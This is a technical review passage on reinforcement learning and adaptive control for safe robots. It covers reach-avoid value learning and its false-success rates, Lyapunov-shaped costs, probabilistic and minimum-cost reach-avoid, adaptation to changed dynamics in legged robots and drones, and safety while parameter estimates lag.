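Hsu and colleagues prove that reach-avoid Q-learning converges when a table stores a separate value for every state and action. The proof assumes that training tries every action in every state infinitely often and that the updates shrink at a suitable rate. A table is impractical for more than a few state variables, so most applications use a neural network. The proof does not cover neural networks, because updating a network's estimate for one state also changes its estimates for others.

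The researchers measured the resulting errors by running the trained policy from many states and comparing each outcome with the network's prediction. A false success is a state where the network predicted safe arrival but the run failed.

| Simulated task | State variables | False-success rate | False-failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car that turns quickly | 3 | 6.6% | 5.1% |
| Car that turns slowly | 3 | 7.9% | 2.5% |
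| Lunar lander | 6 | 20% | 4% |
| One car evading another | 6 | 23.3% | 6.7% |

The exact solution can produce only false failures, but the networks had higher rates of false successes than of false failures on every task. A better policy might have reached the goal safely from some of these falsely predicted successes, but the trained policy, which is the one a user has to rely on, did not.

One likely cause is the minimum over actions, which tends to select estimates that are too low. Suppose three actions each have a true value of 0.05, which means that none succeeds, and the network's errors are −0.1, 0 and 0.1. The lowest estimate is then −0.05, which counts as a success. Hsu and colleagues used a second network to reduce this bias, but the errors in the table remained.

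Running the policy in an accurate simulator corrects the prediction for that policy, and a later section explains how a run-time supervisor can use this correction. The simulation does not account for an opponent who acts differently from the simulated one. In the game with two cars, the researchers took states from which the evading car reached its target against a trained pursuer, then tried up to 59,049 action sequences for the pursuer. In 33% of the sampled states, they found a sequence that changed the outcome.

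A high discount factor makes the accepted set less pessimistic but makes training harder. When the researchers started with γ = 0.99, learning was extremely slow and the network did not learn the values well. For several tasks, they instead started with γ = 0.8 and halved the gap between γ and 1 after every 5% of training. In the corridor, this would extend the longest accepted route from 3 steps to 6, then 13, then 27, so the accepted set would grow outwards from the goal.

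### Rewards shaped by a Lyapunov function

Running hundreds of thousands of training updates is practical in simulation but seldom on a real machine. Much of the training goes into learning how an action affects outcomes much later. A Lyapunov function can shorten this task because it shows after a single step whether the machine has made progress.

Castaneda Garcia-Rozas (2023), in *Safe Control of Robotic Systems under Uncertainty*, a doctoral dissertation at Berkeley, adds the change in a candidate Lyapunov function V to the cost of each step:

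V(x′) − V(x) + ℓ(x, u)

Here x′ is the next state, and ℓ is an ordinary cost that grows with the distance from the goal and the effort of the action u. Steps now have a lower cost if they reduce V.

Suppose a position x changes by u at each step, so x′ = x + u, and let the ordinary cost be ℓ = x² + u². With a discount factor of 0, the policy considers only the current step. The best action under the ordinary cost is then u = 0, because the current position is already fixed and any movement increases ℓ, so the machine never approaches its goal at x = 0. With V = 2x² added, the best action is u = −2x/3, which reduces the distance to the goal to a third of its previous value at every step.

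With a discount factor of 1, the changes in V add up to the difference between its last and first values. For any run that reaches the goal, this difference depends only on the starting state, so the best policies are the same as under the ordinary cost. The designer can choose a factor between 0 and 1 according to how far they trust V. A low factor makes learning faster, while a higher one lets the policy correct for a poor V by accepting a temporary rise in it.

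The dissertation also shows how much error the training can tolerate. Let C be a bound on the ratio between the best achievable total cost from a state and the part of ℓ that depends on that state alone. Let δ be a similar bound on how far the trained policy falls short of the best. The system is certain to converge if

C + δ < 1/(1 − γ)

Under the ordinary cost, C is at least 1. If C is 10, the condition requires γ to be above 0.9 even for a perfect policy. With V included, C is zero or negative if every state has an action that lowers V by at least the cost of the step, as in the example above. A perfect policy then converges at any discount factor, and at γ = 0 an imperfect one still converges if δ is below 1.

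Castaneda Garcia-Rozas tested the method on two real machines:

| Machine | Where V came from | Real data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-legged robot that tracked its speed poorly | A simplified model of the robot | 5 minutes | Much closer tracking |
| The same robot carrying a third of its own weight | The same kind of model | 1 minute | Tracking error cut to about a third |
| Cart and pole | Values that a network had learned in simulation | 20 seconds | Reliable swing-up, even after several pushes |

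The cart's original policy had trained for about 15,000 seconds in simulation and failed on the real machine. After 10 seconds of real data, the corrected policy could swing the pole up but still failed from some starting states. After another 10 seconds of data, it was reliable.

The comparisons with ordinary rewards took place in simulation. The four-legged robot reached a similar tracking error after about 2,000 steps with V and 24,000 without it. For a two-legged robot with doubled masses, the new cost worked within 40,000 steps, or 40 seconds of walking, while the ordinary reward had not matched it after 1.2 million steps.

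These results depend on V still being suitable for the changed machine. In simulation, the method worked with a cart that had three times the expected mass and friction, but it failed when the pole's length and mass were halved. The added term addresses only convergence, so the designer still needs a penalty, a cost limit or some other way to keep the system out of the unsafe set. Each robot began with a controller that already did part of the job, and training added a correction to it.

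Adding V(x′) − V(x) also differs from the usual reward shaping, which multiplies V(x′) by γ and so leaves the best policy unchanged at every discount factor. The dissertation's version is meant to change the best policy, because the best policy under the ordinary cost may be unsuitable when γ is low.

### When outcomes depend on chance

When the dynamics are random, training can maximize the probability of reaching the goal safely. *Physics-informed Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Reach-Avoid Analysis* shows that an ordinary sum of rewards can represent this probability exactly. The method includes the remaining time in the state and freezes the machine as soon as it enters the goal set or the unsafe set. When time runs out, the method gives an undiscounted reward of 1 if the machine is in the goal set and 0 otherwise, so the average reward across runs is the probability of success.

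In the corridor, this reward gives 0 for the route through the hazard and 1 for the detour, if there is time for three steps. A sum of rewards can therefore encode the task. Under the earlier success reward, the hazard route scored higher because the trip continued after the harm and discounting lowered the score of the longer detour. The new reward still sets no separate limit on harm.

The paper also trains the network to satisfy the differential equation that the true probability obeys. If the remaining violations of the equation are small and the network is smooth enough, its estimate is close to the probability that the trained policy achieves. This is a stronger result than ordinary training offers, but the method needs the equations of motion and assumes that noise acts directly on every state variable. The assumption would fail for the cart, because random variation in the push would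 act directly on the velocity but not on the position. The paper demonstrates the method on a one-dimensional problem with a known answer and on a simulated drifting car, whose state has eight variables including time.

*Temporal Difference Learning of Probabilistic Reach-Avoid Value Functions* (Fontanari, Crestaz and colleagues, 2026) estimates the same probability without any equations. The method trains a network on runs of an existing policy. The training target is 0 in the unsafe set, 1 in the goal set and the network's own estimate for the next state everywhere else. Because there is no discount, the method has to assume that every run eventually enters one of the two sets. If a robot could circle in a closed room forever, the problem of multiple solutions would return.

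They compared this with a method that assumes the worst possible disturbance at every step, using a simulated drone race and a one-legged hopping robot with random disturbances. To check the predictions, they ran the policy 4,000 times from each of 1,000 states and recorded whether it succeeded at least 99% of the time. At its standard threshold, the probability method missed fewer failing states and raised fewer false alarms than the worst-case method on the drone. On the hopper, its false-alarm rate was close to zero, and its median rate of missed failures was about 4 percentage points lower than the worst-case method's.

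A worst-case method should miss no failures, but Fontanari and colleagues suggest that the disturbance it learned on the hopper was not the worst one. The probability method, however, took about eight and a half hours on the hopper, compared with six minutes for the worst-case method. It also needed the goal set. When trained on failures alone, it classified every state as unsafe, because the only fixed value it received was 0.

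### Reaching the goal at the lowest cost

Many machines should also save energy or time, as long as this doesn't make them much less likely to arrive safely. Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, train a policy to minimise cost while keeping the probability of safe arrival at or above a threshold p. For a given policy, they use a different discounted equation:

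J(s) = max{U(s), min{G(s), γ × average of J(s′)}}

The function U equals M in the unsafe set and −M elsewhere. The function G equals −M in the goal set and is positive elsewhere. If J(s) is negative, the policy reaches the goal safely from state s with probability at least −J(s)/M.

This discount shrinks future values towards zero instead of mixing in the present margins, so it cannot change their sign. With γ = 0.9, a three-step route that is certain to succeed has the value −0.729M, and the value of such a route stays negative at any length. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) presents another discounted equation that preserves the exact reachable set, and tests it on a simulated car that must avoid an unsafe region.

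The probability bound still becomes weak over long routes. It is 0.729 for the three-step route and only 0.37 for a 100-step route with γ = 0.99, even when both are certain to succeed. Pan and colleagues therefore divide the bound by the average of γᵀ over successful runs, where T is the arrival time. This gives the correct probability of 1 in both examples. The training algorithm uses this corrected value, but in general it is an estimate and no longer a proven lower bound.

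Where the estimated probability of safe arrival is at least p, the policy learns mainly to reduce cost. Elsewhere, it learns to raise that probability. When an update that would reduce cost conflicts with one that would raise the probability, the algorithm removes the conflicting part of each. Training provably converges, but only to a point where small changes no longer improve the substitute objective. The resulting policy is not guaranteed to minimize cost or meet the threshold.

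In simulation, with p = 0.5, the policy reached the goal safely in 78.5% of runs on a navigation task and 88.7% on a task with a fixed-wing aircraft. An earlier method designed for systems without randomness achieved 62.3% and 74.0% with the same amount of training. Neither task involved randomness, so the failures came from imperfect learning. With 10% noise in its actions, a simulated hopping robot succeeded in 94.3% of runs.

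The threshold p also affected the hopping robot's policy. With p = 0, the robot hardly moved, since standing still had the lowest cost. Values from 0.1 to 0.7 gave high success rates at moderate cost. Above 0.7, the cost rose sharply and the success rate barely improved.

Pan and colleagues also tested constrained reinforcement learning. Limiting the average cost over all runs worked much better than limiting the average cost over the worst runs, which made some policies so cautious that they rarely reached the goal. Cost accrued at every step in these tasks, so any attempt to reach the goal used up some of the allowed cost. Limiting cost over the worst runs may still suit tasks where cost accrues only in the unsafe set.

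### Exploring on a real machine

A policy usually learns that an action is bad by trying it. In Hsu and colleagues' experiments, 95% of actions were random at the start of training and 5% at the end. On a real car whose policy chose ten actions a second, even the final rate would mean a random action every two seconds on average. A limit on average cost gives no protection during training, because it applies to the policy that training is meant to produce, and early policies may exceed it many times over.

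Margins make training less dangerous because the designer can calculate how close a robot is to a person, so the robot does not have to hit anybody to learn that contact is bad. But it still has to learn which states make contact unavoidable. The convergence proof for reach-avoid Q-learning also requires random starts across the whole state space. *SuPLE* (Nguyen, Polani and Tiomkin, 2024) points out that real robots usually start from rest, with a pendulum hanging down or a robot on the ground, and are hard to place in arbitrary states.

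It makes sense to learn the reach-avoid value in simulation, where collisions are harmless, and use the real machine only for a correction. Castaneda Garcia-Rozas limited the correction on the cart to 4 of the motor's 10 volts. This restricts how much a bad update can change the cart's motion, although 4 volts in the wrong direction may still drive it off its track.

Hsu and colleagues suggest letting a machine explore freely inside the discounted reach-avoid set and switching to the reach-avoid policy near its edge. This is sound for the exact set because it contains no false successes. But the network for the lunar lander had a false-success rate of 20%, and a boundary from such a network needs an independent check before anyone uses it to protect a real machine.

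## Training one policy for changing objectives and changing dynamics

The training methods described so far produce a policy for one objective and one machine. A failing battery or a changed load may require a different action in the same state. The usual remedy is to give the policy an extra input that describes what has changed, and to train it over a range of that input's values. One network then represents a family of policies, and changing the input switches the policy immediately.

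A delivery cart that sets its own speed u, up to 1 metre per second, shows why the network needs α as an input. Each second adds a penalty of α for time and (1 − α)u² for effort, so the penalty per metre is α/u + (1 − α)u. The best speed is √(α/(1 − α)), up to the limit of 1. This gives a third of a metre per second for α = 0.1, half a metre per second for α = 0.2 and full speed for α = 0.5. A network trained on examples of all three without α would have three different target speeds for every position, and its output would settle near their average of 0.61, which is wrong for all of them. With α as an input, the examples no longer conflict, and the network can also interpolate to values such as α = 0.15.

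The extra input for changed dynamics might describe friction, load or motor strength. A person can choose and enter an objective, but a machine usually has to estimate its dynamics from how it moves.

### From saving effort to saving time

Sprague and colleagues applied the idea to the cart and pole from the first section. The cost of a swing-up is the total over time of

(1 − α)u² + α

so α = 0 counts only effort and α = 1 counts only time. The expert is a program that computes optimal trajectories using Pontryagin's minimum principle, a condition that every optimal trajectory must satisfy. The principle adds four numbers to the state, called costates. Each costate gives the rate at which the remaining cost changes with one of the state variables. At every moment, the best push minimises the running cost plus the costates multiplied by the rates of change of the state. Only two terms in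 this sum depend on the push:

σu + (1 − α)u², where σ = λ_v − λ_ω cos θ

λ_v and λ_ω are the costates for the cart's velocity and the pole's angular velocity. For α below 1, the minimum is at u = −σ/(2(1 − α)), or at the nearest limit if that value is outside the range −1 to 1. For example, with σ = 0.4, the best push is −0.2 at α = 0, −0.4 at α = 0.5 and −1 at α = 0.8.

At α = 1, the squared term disappears and only σu remains. This term is smallest at u = −1 when σ is positive and at u = +1 when σ is negative. The time-optimal policy therefore always pushes at full strength and reverses direction whenever σ changes sign. The paper swaps the two cases for σ, so a program that followed the printed rule would maximize σu instead of minimizing it. The swap also contradicts the paper's formula for α below 1.

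The sudden reversals make the time-optimal problem hard to solve directly. The solver guesses the duration and the four starting costates, integrates the equations forward, and adjusts the guess until the pole ends upright and at rest with the cart in the middle. This needs a good first guess. At α = 0 the push varies smoothly and a solution is easier to find, so Sprague and colleagues start there, use the solution as the guess for a slightly larger α, and continue until α = 1. If a step fails, the program returns to the last successful solution and tries a smaller step. This technique, called homotopy continuation, is normally used just to solve the hard problem, but here the intermediate solutions are demonstrations too.

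The same technique extends the data to other starting states. The program shifts the starting state slightly, solves the problem again using the previous solution as its initial guess, and repeats. It then works through the range of α from these starting states. For the pendulum, this gave 945 trajectories, or 577,480 examples that pair a state and a value of α with the best push. In a second problem, a 1,000-kilogram spacecraft with a very weak engine flies from Earth to the orbit of Mars, and α sets the trade-off between propellant and time. This problem gave 5,525 trajectories and about 2.1 million examples.

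At α = 0, the objective counts only effort. The delivery cart's best speed falls to zero as α does, so at this setting the cart never arrives. The pendulum model has no friction, so gentler pushes over more swings use less and less total effort. With unlimited time, there is therefore no minimum-effort swing-up, and the solver's answer at α = 0 can only be the best among similar trajectories. A designer who needs the machine to arrive should keep some weight on time or set a deadline.

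### How close the policies came to the optimum

Sprague and colleagues trained networks of four sizes to imitate the solutions. They then ran each policy from the standard starting state at eleven values of α from 0 to 1 and measured how far its trajectory fell short of the optimal one.

| Hidden layers × units per layer | Pendulum: mean gap | Pendulum: largest gap | Spacecraft: mean gap | Spacecraft: largest gap |
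|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 50 | 2.6% | 8.4% | 1.6% | 5.1% |
| 4 × 50 | 1.9% | 4.6% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| 2 × 100 | 2.2% | 6.9% | 0.6% | 1.3% |
| 4 × 100 | 2.2% | 5.3% | 0.5% | 1.0% |

A single small network came within a few per cent of the optimum for most trade-offs. The network with the lowest imitation error did not produce the best swing-ups. On held-out pendulum data, the error was 0.037 with four layers of 100 units and 0.043 with four layers of 50, but the smaller network had the smaller mean gap. Covering a family of objectives may also have reduced accuracy. The errors are at least 15 times the 0.0023 that Sprague and Ögren reported in 2018 for a single policy, although the data and networks differ too much for a fair comparison.

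These measurements kept α fixed in each run, but the method is meant to let α change during a run. The paper illustrates one such run, in which α rises from 0 to 0.5 after two units of time and to 1 after four, and the push changes from a gentle profile to a time-optimal one. At the moment of switching, the pole is in a state that an effort-saving swing-up passes through, and the time-optimal demonstrations may never have come near it. The shifted starting states help only if they spread far enough to cover such states. A designer could test whether they do by switching at many different moments, or could add demonstrations that start halfway along another objective's trajectory.

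### What the objective input leaves open

A person or another program has to set α. For the delivery cart, covering d metres at speed u takes an effort of ud. At α = 0.1, a 10-metre trip takes 3.3 units, so a battery with 3 units left will run out on the way, even though the cart is saving energy as α specifies. To finish the trip, the cart needs an α of about 0.08 or less. Choosing the right α for a failing battery requires a model of the remaining energy, which the policy does not contain.

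The demonstrations also contain no unsafe set. The pendulum's cost function does not keep the cart on its track, and the path changes with α, so a cart that avoids a crate at one value of α may hit it at another. The designer could add the crate to the optimiser's constraints and its position to the policy's inputs, but each added input multiplies the number of situations the data must cover.

The new objective must also belong to the family of objectives used in training. For example, a policy trained to trade time against effort has no setting for a smoother ride. A new destination along the track is an exception, because the equations of motion do not depend on the cart's position. The designer can subtract the new destination from x and pass the result to the policy, as long as the result stays within the trained range.

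Convergence for every constant α does not guarantee convergence when α keeps changing, because pushes under one setting may undo the swing that the machine built up under another. A supervisor that sets α from a noisy battery reading should therefore not change α at every step.

### One policy for a range of dynamics

The simplest way to prepare a policy for changed dynamics is domain randomisation, which trains it in a simulator that varies friction, mass and other properties at random. The policy does not receive these values as extra input, so it has to find behaviour that works across their range.

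A policy that uses one rule for all dynamics can correct errors more slowly than one that knows the dynamics. Suppose the delivery cart's position relative to the goal is x metres and each command u moves it by bu, so that its next position is x + bu. With a full load b is 0.5, and when the cart is empty b is 1.5. If the policy knows b, it can command u = −x/b and arrive in one step. If it has to use one rule u = −kx for both loads, k = 1 minimizes the worst-case error. The full cart then undershoots and the empty one overshoots, and each step only halves the distance to the goal. For a range of b from 0.1 to 1.9, the best single rule leaves 90% of the error after each step in the worst case.

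Eschmann, Albani and Loianno (2025) make the same argument for quadrotors in *RAPTOR*. If a state is critical only for weaker aircraft, a policy that has no information about which aircraft it is controlling must act to save the weaker ones, even when it is controlling an agile aircraft that could safely carry on. The advantage is that the policy makes no estimate that could be wrong.

The cart can do better if its policy remembers recent motion. Dividing the distance moved in one step by the command u gives b, the input the policy was missing.

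### Inferring the change from recent motion

In *RMA*, Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) turned this into a training method called Rapid Motor Adaptation, which many later methods for legged robots follow. They trained a policy for a 12-kilogram four-legged robot in two phases, both in simulation.

In the first phase, reinforcement learning trains the policy with privileged information, which consists of 17 numbers that describe the load and its position, the strength of each motor, the friction and the terrain height. A small network compresses these into eight numbers, which the policy takes as extra input. The real robot has no access to the 17 numbers, so the second phase trains another network, the adaptation module, to estimate the eight from the last half second of states and actions. The simulator supplies the correct values for this training. As in DAgger, the training data come from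 runs in which the policy uses the module's imperfect estimates, so the module also learns from clumsy walking.

The module estimates the compressed numbers because the policy needs only what affects its actions. A heavier load and a weaker motor may have nearly the same effect on a step, and telling them apart would then be both difficult and pointless. The simulation results support this choice:

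| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Policy that receives the true values | 76.2% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation | 73.5% |
| Domain randomisation | 62.4% |
| Estimating the 17 physical values directly | 56.5% |
| Rapid Motor Adaptation without its adaptation module | 52.1% |

The last row shows that once a policy has learned to rely on the extra input, it does worse without a good estimate than a policy that never had the input.

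In these tests, the conditions changed about once a second, compared with every two and a half seconds in training. But the ranges were only a little wider than in training, with loads of up to 7 kilograms instead of 6, so the table provides little evidence about truly unforeseen events. The real robot provides some, since it carried up to 12 kilograms with a high success rate, crossed an oily patch in 90% of runs, and managed a flight of stairs, which training had never included, in 70% of trials. Most of the indoor tests had only five trials each. The robot had no camera, and Kumar and colleagues report that it sometimes failed when stairs dropped suddenly or rocks blocked several legs at once.

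O'Connell, Shi and colleagues (2022), in *Neural-Fly Enables Rapid Learning for Agile Flight in Strong Winds*, adapted a much smaller part of the controller and obtained a proof. Their drone follows a given path using a model-based controller, and learning supplies only an estimate of the force from the wind:

estimated force = φ(state) · a

The function φ is a network that the researchers trained in advance, and a is a short list of weights that the drone updates in flight. This separation helps because the force changes quickly as the drone turns, even in a steady wind. If the force is roughly a times the drone's speed, for instance, the drone only has to estimate the constant a instead of tracking the force through every turn. To keep wind-specific information out of φ, the researchers penalised φ during training whenever a second network could identify from its output which wind the data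 came from.

The training data were 12 minutes of flight in six steady winds of up to 22 kilometres per hour. The table gives the average distance from the path in centimetres.

| Controller | No wind | 30.6 km/h | 43.6 km/h | Varying, 22–39 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tracking controller | 10.8 | 14.7 | 21.6 | 28.2 |
| Fast direct estimate of the force (INDI) | 6.3 | 8.2 | 10.1 | 10.3 |
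| Neural-Fly with a constant in place of φ | 5.0 | 6.9 | 11.2 | 12.1 |
| Neural-Fly with φ from another drone | 3.4 | 5.9 | 9.4 | 8.0 |
| Neural-Fly | 2.9 | 5.3 | 8.7 | 6.9 |

Replacing the constant with the learned function reduces the error from 12.1 to 6.9 centimetres in the varying wind, although training contained only steady winds. The stability proof shows that the tracking error shrinks exponentially to within a bound that depends on how well φ and a can represent the real force. The proof covers convergence towards a path and does not define a set of unsafe states to avoid. The drone also flew through gates with about 10 centimetres to spare, but in a wind of only about 11 kilometres per hour. At 43.6 kilometres per hour, an average error of 8.7 centimetres would leave hardly any room.

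### Wider training and longer memory

Later work trains policies on far more varied machines. Eschmann and colleagues generated 1,000 simulated quadrotors, trained a separate teacher policy for each, and then trained one small student network to imitate all the teachers. The student does not receive the aircraft's properties, but its recurrent layer carries information from one step to the next, so it can infer within milliseconds how the aircraft responds.

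The student has only 2,084 parameters, so it fits on the microcontroller of a tiny drone. The researchers flew it without retraining on ten real quadrotors weighing from 32 grams to 2.4 kilograms. Nine were within the range of the training data, and the tenth had a flexible frame. They also tested it with different propellers, in wind, while hitting the aircraft with a tool in flight, and on an aircraft whose thrust-to-weight ratio was more than twice the highest in training. These results are strong evidence that the student can fly a broad range of quadrotors. But most of the aircraft were types the designers had deliberately prepared for, and the method has no proof of convergence.

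*LocoFormer* (Liu, Pathak and Agarwal, 2025) extended the approach to robots with different bodies by training a policy on randomly generated two-legged, four-legged and wheeled robots. The policy is a transformer, the type of network behind language models, and can draw on many seconds of past motion, including earlier attempts that ended in a fall. In one configuration, its memory covers 896 steps, or about 18 seconds. Training maximizes the total reward over several attempts, so the policy benefits from using the first ones to learn about the robot's body.

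The researchers tested it in simulation on ten commercial robots that were not used in training. They scored its progress towards a random goal from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Average score |
|---|---|
| Trained for the particular robot | 0.99 |
| LocoFormer after 5 seconds of adaptation | 0.98 |
| LocoFormer at once | 0.96 |
| Transformer with the body's description but a short memory | 0.78 |
| Recurrent network with the same training | 0.37 |

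A long memory helped more here than an accurate description of the robot's body. The recurrent network worked well on quadrotors but scored poorly here, probably because legged and wheeled robots differ from each other more than quadrotors do. On real robots, LocoFormer kept walking with a locked knee, which training had not included, and switched from rolling to walking when the researchers locked the wheels.

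Learning from falls improves convergence but reduces safety. If the unsafe set includes falls, as it would for a robot next to a person, a robot that falls on its first attempt has already failed, even if it learns from the fall. The progress measure also barely reflects this failure, because a robot that falls over just before reaching its goal scores almost as well as one that arrives.

Two papers address failures in the middle of a run. The robot in *Rapid Embodiment Adaptation for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2026) infers its load and joint limits from a short history. When the researchers suddenly added 5 kilograms or restricted the joints of one leg, a policy without adaptation typically fell soon afterwards. The adaptive policy kept the robot stable for longer on hardware, though it occasionally failed in extreme settings. In *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*,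 Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026) trained a policy to cope with motors that lose power. The policy also chooses the rhythm of the gait, because a heavy robot cannot avoid falling by taking the rapid steps that a small one uses. They tested it on a real 68-kilogram robot, but only on flat ground.

### When the change is outside the trained range

Each of these policies adapts by changing its input while its parameters stay fixed. *FADA* (2026) points out that such a policy can use new information only through the mapping from input to action that it learned in training. If training varied only friction and load, the policy can represent a bent leg only as some combination of the two, and the resulting action may suit neither the leg nor the ground. *Dynamics Are Learned, Not Told* (2026) similarly criticizes methods that encode a fixed list of physical parameters, because they become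 brittle when a change is not on the list or several changes happen at once. It proposes grouping situations by how the dynamics affect the outcome of actions, and reports better results in simulation, including with parameters that are not on the list.

The alternative is to change the policy's parameters after the event. In *SHOES* (2026), researchers put shoes on a four-legged robot, which slowed its walking, then continued training on the robot itself for 30,000 control steps, or about ten minutes at 50 actions per second. A sampler kept exploration within set bounds, and no run needed an emergency stop. The original policy had reached only half the commanded speed when walking backwards barefoot. After the new training, the robot walked backwards faster than that in shoes, so the training had also corrected some of the original mismatch between simulation and reality.

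*Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026) adapts a policy to degraded hardware by retraining it in a learned world model. The robot first collects new motion data and updates the part of the model that predicts dynamics, leaving the part that predicts reward unchanged. This suits a robot that can no longer measure its reward, as long as the reward predictions remain accurate in the changed conditions.

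Retraining can handle changes that no input describes, but the machine has to avoid failure until retraining finishes. Ten minutes of retraining is practical for a robot in shoes but not for a drone that has just lost a propeller. Methods that adjust only a few coefficients, such as Neural-Fly, fall in between. *Zero to Autonomy in Real-Time* (Ward, Etter and colleagues, 2025) updates a vehicle's motion model this way from a few seconds of data and passes it to a planner. The method reduced collisions compared with a fixed model and an earlier learning method, both in simulation and on a real wheeled robot, including at an ice rink.

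### Conditions in which no policy is safe

A wide training range can include conditions in which every policy fails. For example, a car that is 50 metres behind a slower one and closing at 20 metres per second must brake at 20²/(2 × 50) = 4 metres per second squared or more to avoid a collision. It can do this on a dry road, but if ice limits braking to 1 metre per second squared, it will crash whatever the policy does.

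This causes trouble for worst-case training, in which an adversary chooses the condition where the policy does worst. The adversary always picks the ice, where every policy gets the same score, so training cannot improve the policy. Domain randomisation avoids this problem but gives little weight to rare conditions that are difficult but survivable. If the available braking varies evenly between 0 and 10, only 2% of episodes fall between 4.0 and 4.2, where the car must brake almost fully and at once. Crashing in all of these episodes lowers a policy's success rate by only two percentage points.

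*Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning* (So, Yu and colleagues, 2026) looks for the largest set of conditions in which one policy can stay safe, while training the policy on that set. A condition can specify the starting state, the dynamics and the unsafe set, and the policy may use it as an input.

Their method, Feasibility-Guided Exploration, relies on an asymmetry. If the dynamics are deterministic, one safe run proves that a condition is survivable. A crash proves nothing, because a better policy might have avoided it. The method keeps a list of conditions that some version of the policy has survived, and trains a classifier on this list together with recent outcomes. The confirmed successes carry enough weight to outvote recent crashes in the same conditions. Training episodes then come from three sources:

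- the original range of conditions
- conditions that the classifier considers unsurvivable, in case the policy can now handle them
- conditions that earlier versions survived but the current policy is likely to fail

The third source prevents the policy from forgetting, and removing it made training unstable. The second source finds new survivable conditions. In one task, a hopping robot had to avoid falling through a small gap between two platforms. Once the policy had mastered the rest of the course, about a third of the samples came from the gap, and the robot learned to recover there. A competing method that prioritises starting states by a different rule never solved this task.

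The researchers compared the method with eight others, including domain randomisation and worst-case training. It had the highest safety rate overall and covered over 50% more of the difficult conditions than the best alternative. These rates exclude conditions that no method survived, even though some may be survivable, because the full set of survivable conditions is unknown.

The method does not require the machine to reach a goal, only to stay safe. It also has no proof of convergence for neural networks, and with random dynamics a single safe run would no longer prove that the machine can stay safe. The classifier could also be useful outside training. If it predicts that a car cannot stay safe on ice at a given speed, the designer can lower the speed limit instead of training for longer.

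### What a damaged machine can still reach

A failure may also put the original goal out of reach. *Reachability with Safety in Response to Unencountered Events*, a research page by the control theorist Yiming Meng, examines which states a system can still reach with certainty after a catastrophe during a mission. The method assumes knowledge of the new dynamics only at the system's present state, together with a limit on how quickly the dynamics can change from one state to another.

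A vehicle on a line shows how far this information goes. Suppose that, after the failure, full power moves it at 1 metre per second from where it stands. Suppose also that its speed at full power can fall by at most 0.5 metres per second for each metre it travels. At a distance r from the start, it can still move at 1 − 0.5r or more, so after t seconds it has covered at least

r(t) = 2(1 − e^(−0.5t))

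The guaranteed distance is 0.79 metres after one second and 1.26 metres after two. It never reaches 2 metres, however long the vehicle drives, because information from the starting point alone can't rule out a stall there. The states within the guaranteed distance form the guaranteed reachable set. This set underestimates what the vehicle can do, so a goal outside it may still be reachable.

Meng, Shafa and colleagues (2024), in *Online Learning and Control Synthesis for Reachable Paths of Unknown Nonlinear Systems*, choose a state on the edge of this set and build a controller that brings the system close to it. The vehicle can then measure its dynamics again and compute a new set from there. If it is still moving at 1 metre per second after the first 0.79 metres, the guarantee applies again from that point. Shafa, Meng and Ornik (2025), in *Reachable Predictive Control*, link such steps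 so that a vehicle with unknown dynamics follows a desired path. Their demonstration covers half a second.

Unlike the other approaches in this section, this one needs no training data that resemble the failure. But it needs a valid limit on how quickly the dynamics can change, and a designer has to justify that limit for a broken machine as well as an intact one. Meng lists tighter sets for underactuated systems as future work. These systems, which include drones and the cart with its pole, cannot accelerate in every direction independently. The set could also help in choosing a new objective. If the home base lies outside it and an emergency landing site lies inside, only the landing site is guaranteed to be reachable.

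### While the estimate is still wrong

Adaptation always lags behind the change, and a policy that relies on an outdated estimate can do worse than one that never adapts. The delivery cart in the earlier example commands u = −x/b, using its estimate of b. Suppose it is fully loaded and has correctly estimated b as 0.5, but at x = 1, one metre from the goal, the load falls off and the true b becomes 1.5. The cart still commands u = −2, which would have moved it 1 metre with the load on but now moves it 3 metres, to x = −2. If there were a wall at x = −0.8, the cart would hit it, while the fixed rule u = −x would have stopped the cart at x = −0.5.

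Without a wall, convergence depends on the estimator. An estimator that uses only the latest step now has the right value, so the cart reaches the goal on its next move. If the estimator averages the last ten steps, its estimate rises by only 0.1 per step. The cart swings from −2 to 3 and then to −3.4, more than three times its starting distance from the goal, before its error begins to shrink. Six steps after the load fell off, the cart is again 1 metre from the goal, and it eventually converges.

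Using only the latest step, however, makes the estimate of b unreliable near the goal, where commands are small and dividing by them magnifies any measurement error. With a command of 0.02 and an error of 1 centimetre in the distance moved, the estimate is off by 0.5. When the cart stands still, the estimate cannot be updated, so a load that falls off goes undetected until the cart's first move, which is also its most dangerous. O'Connell and colleagues describe these as known difficulties of adaptive control. They caution that a naive design can make the system unstable, because the adapted model and the machine's motion affect each other, and that adapting a whole network in flight could produce unpredictable commands.

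Underestimating b is also riskier than overestimating it. With an overestimate, the cart moves too little but still converges, while underestimating b by more than half makes the error grow at every step. A designer should therefore start with a high estimate for this cart.

An adaptive controller such as Aboudonia and Hovakimyan's cannot cancel disturbances that its commands cannot directly oppose. Rahimi and Mesbahi (2023), in *Data-Guided Regulator for Adaptive Nonlinear Control*, explain that a controller facing such disturbances cannot simply act as if its estimate were correct, but must anticipate the period of wrong estimates or be robust enough to withstand it. Their method keeps the state within bounds for a limited time while it collects informative data, and they demonstrate it on a simulated powered landing.

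Training can make the transition less dangerous. Kumar and colleagues changed the conditions during training episodes, so their policy practiced walking with an outdated estimate. This encourages safety but does not prove that the policy would be safe under larger or faster changes than those in training.

To guarantee safety, the policy has to allow for every possible value of b. If b lies between 0.5 and 1.5, the cart at x = 1 is certain to stay clear of the wall at −0.8 only if the command is above −1.2. This limit would have prevented the crash, but it would have left a still-loaded cart about 0.4 metres short of the goal after one step. *An Error-Based Safety Buffer for Safe Adaptive Control (Extended Version)* (2025) presents a controller that assumes the worst parameter error near the unsafe set and gradually relaxes that assumption with distance.

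*Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) proves safety in advance for any bounds on the unknown quantities and tightens the bounds during operation. If observations narrow b to between 0.4 and 0.6, the same calculation permits any command above −3. Tightening the bounds is sound only while b cannot change. If the load may fall off at any moment, measurements from before the fall don't bound b afterwards, so the cart has to keep the original limit.

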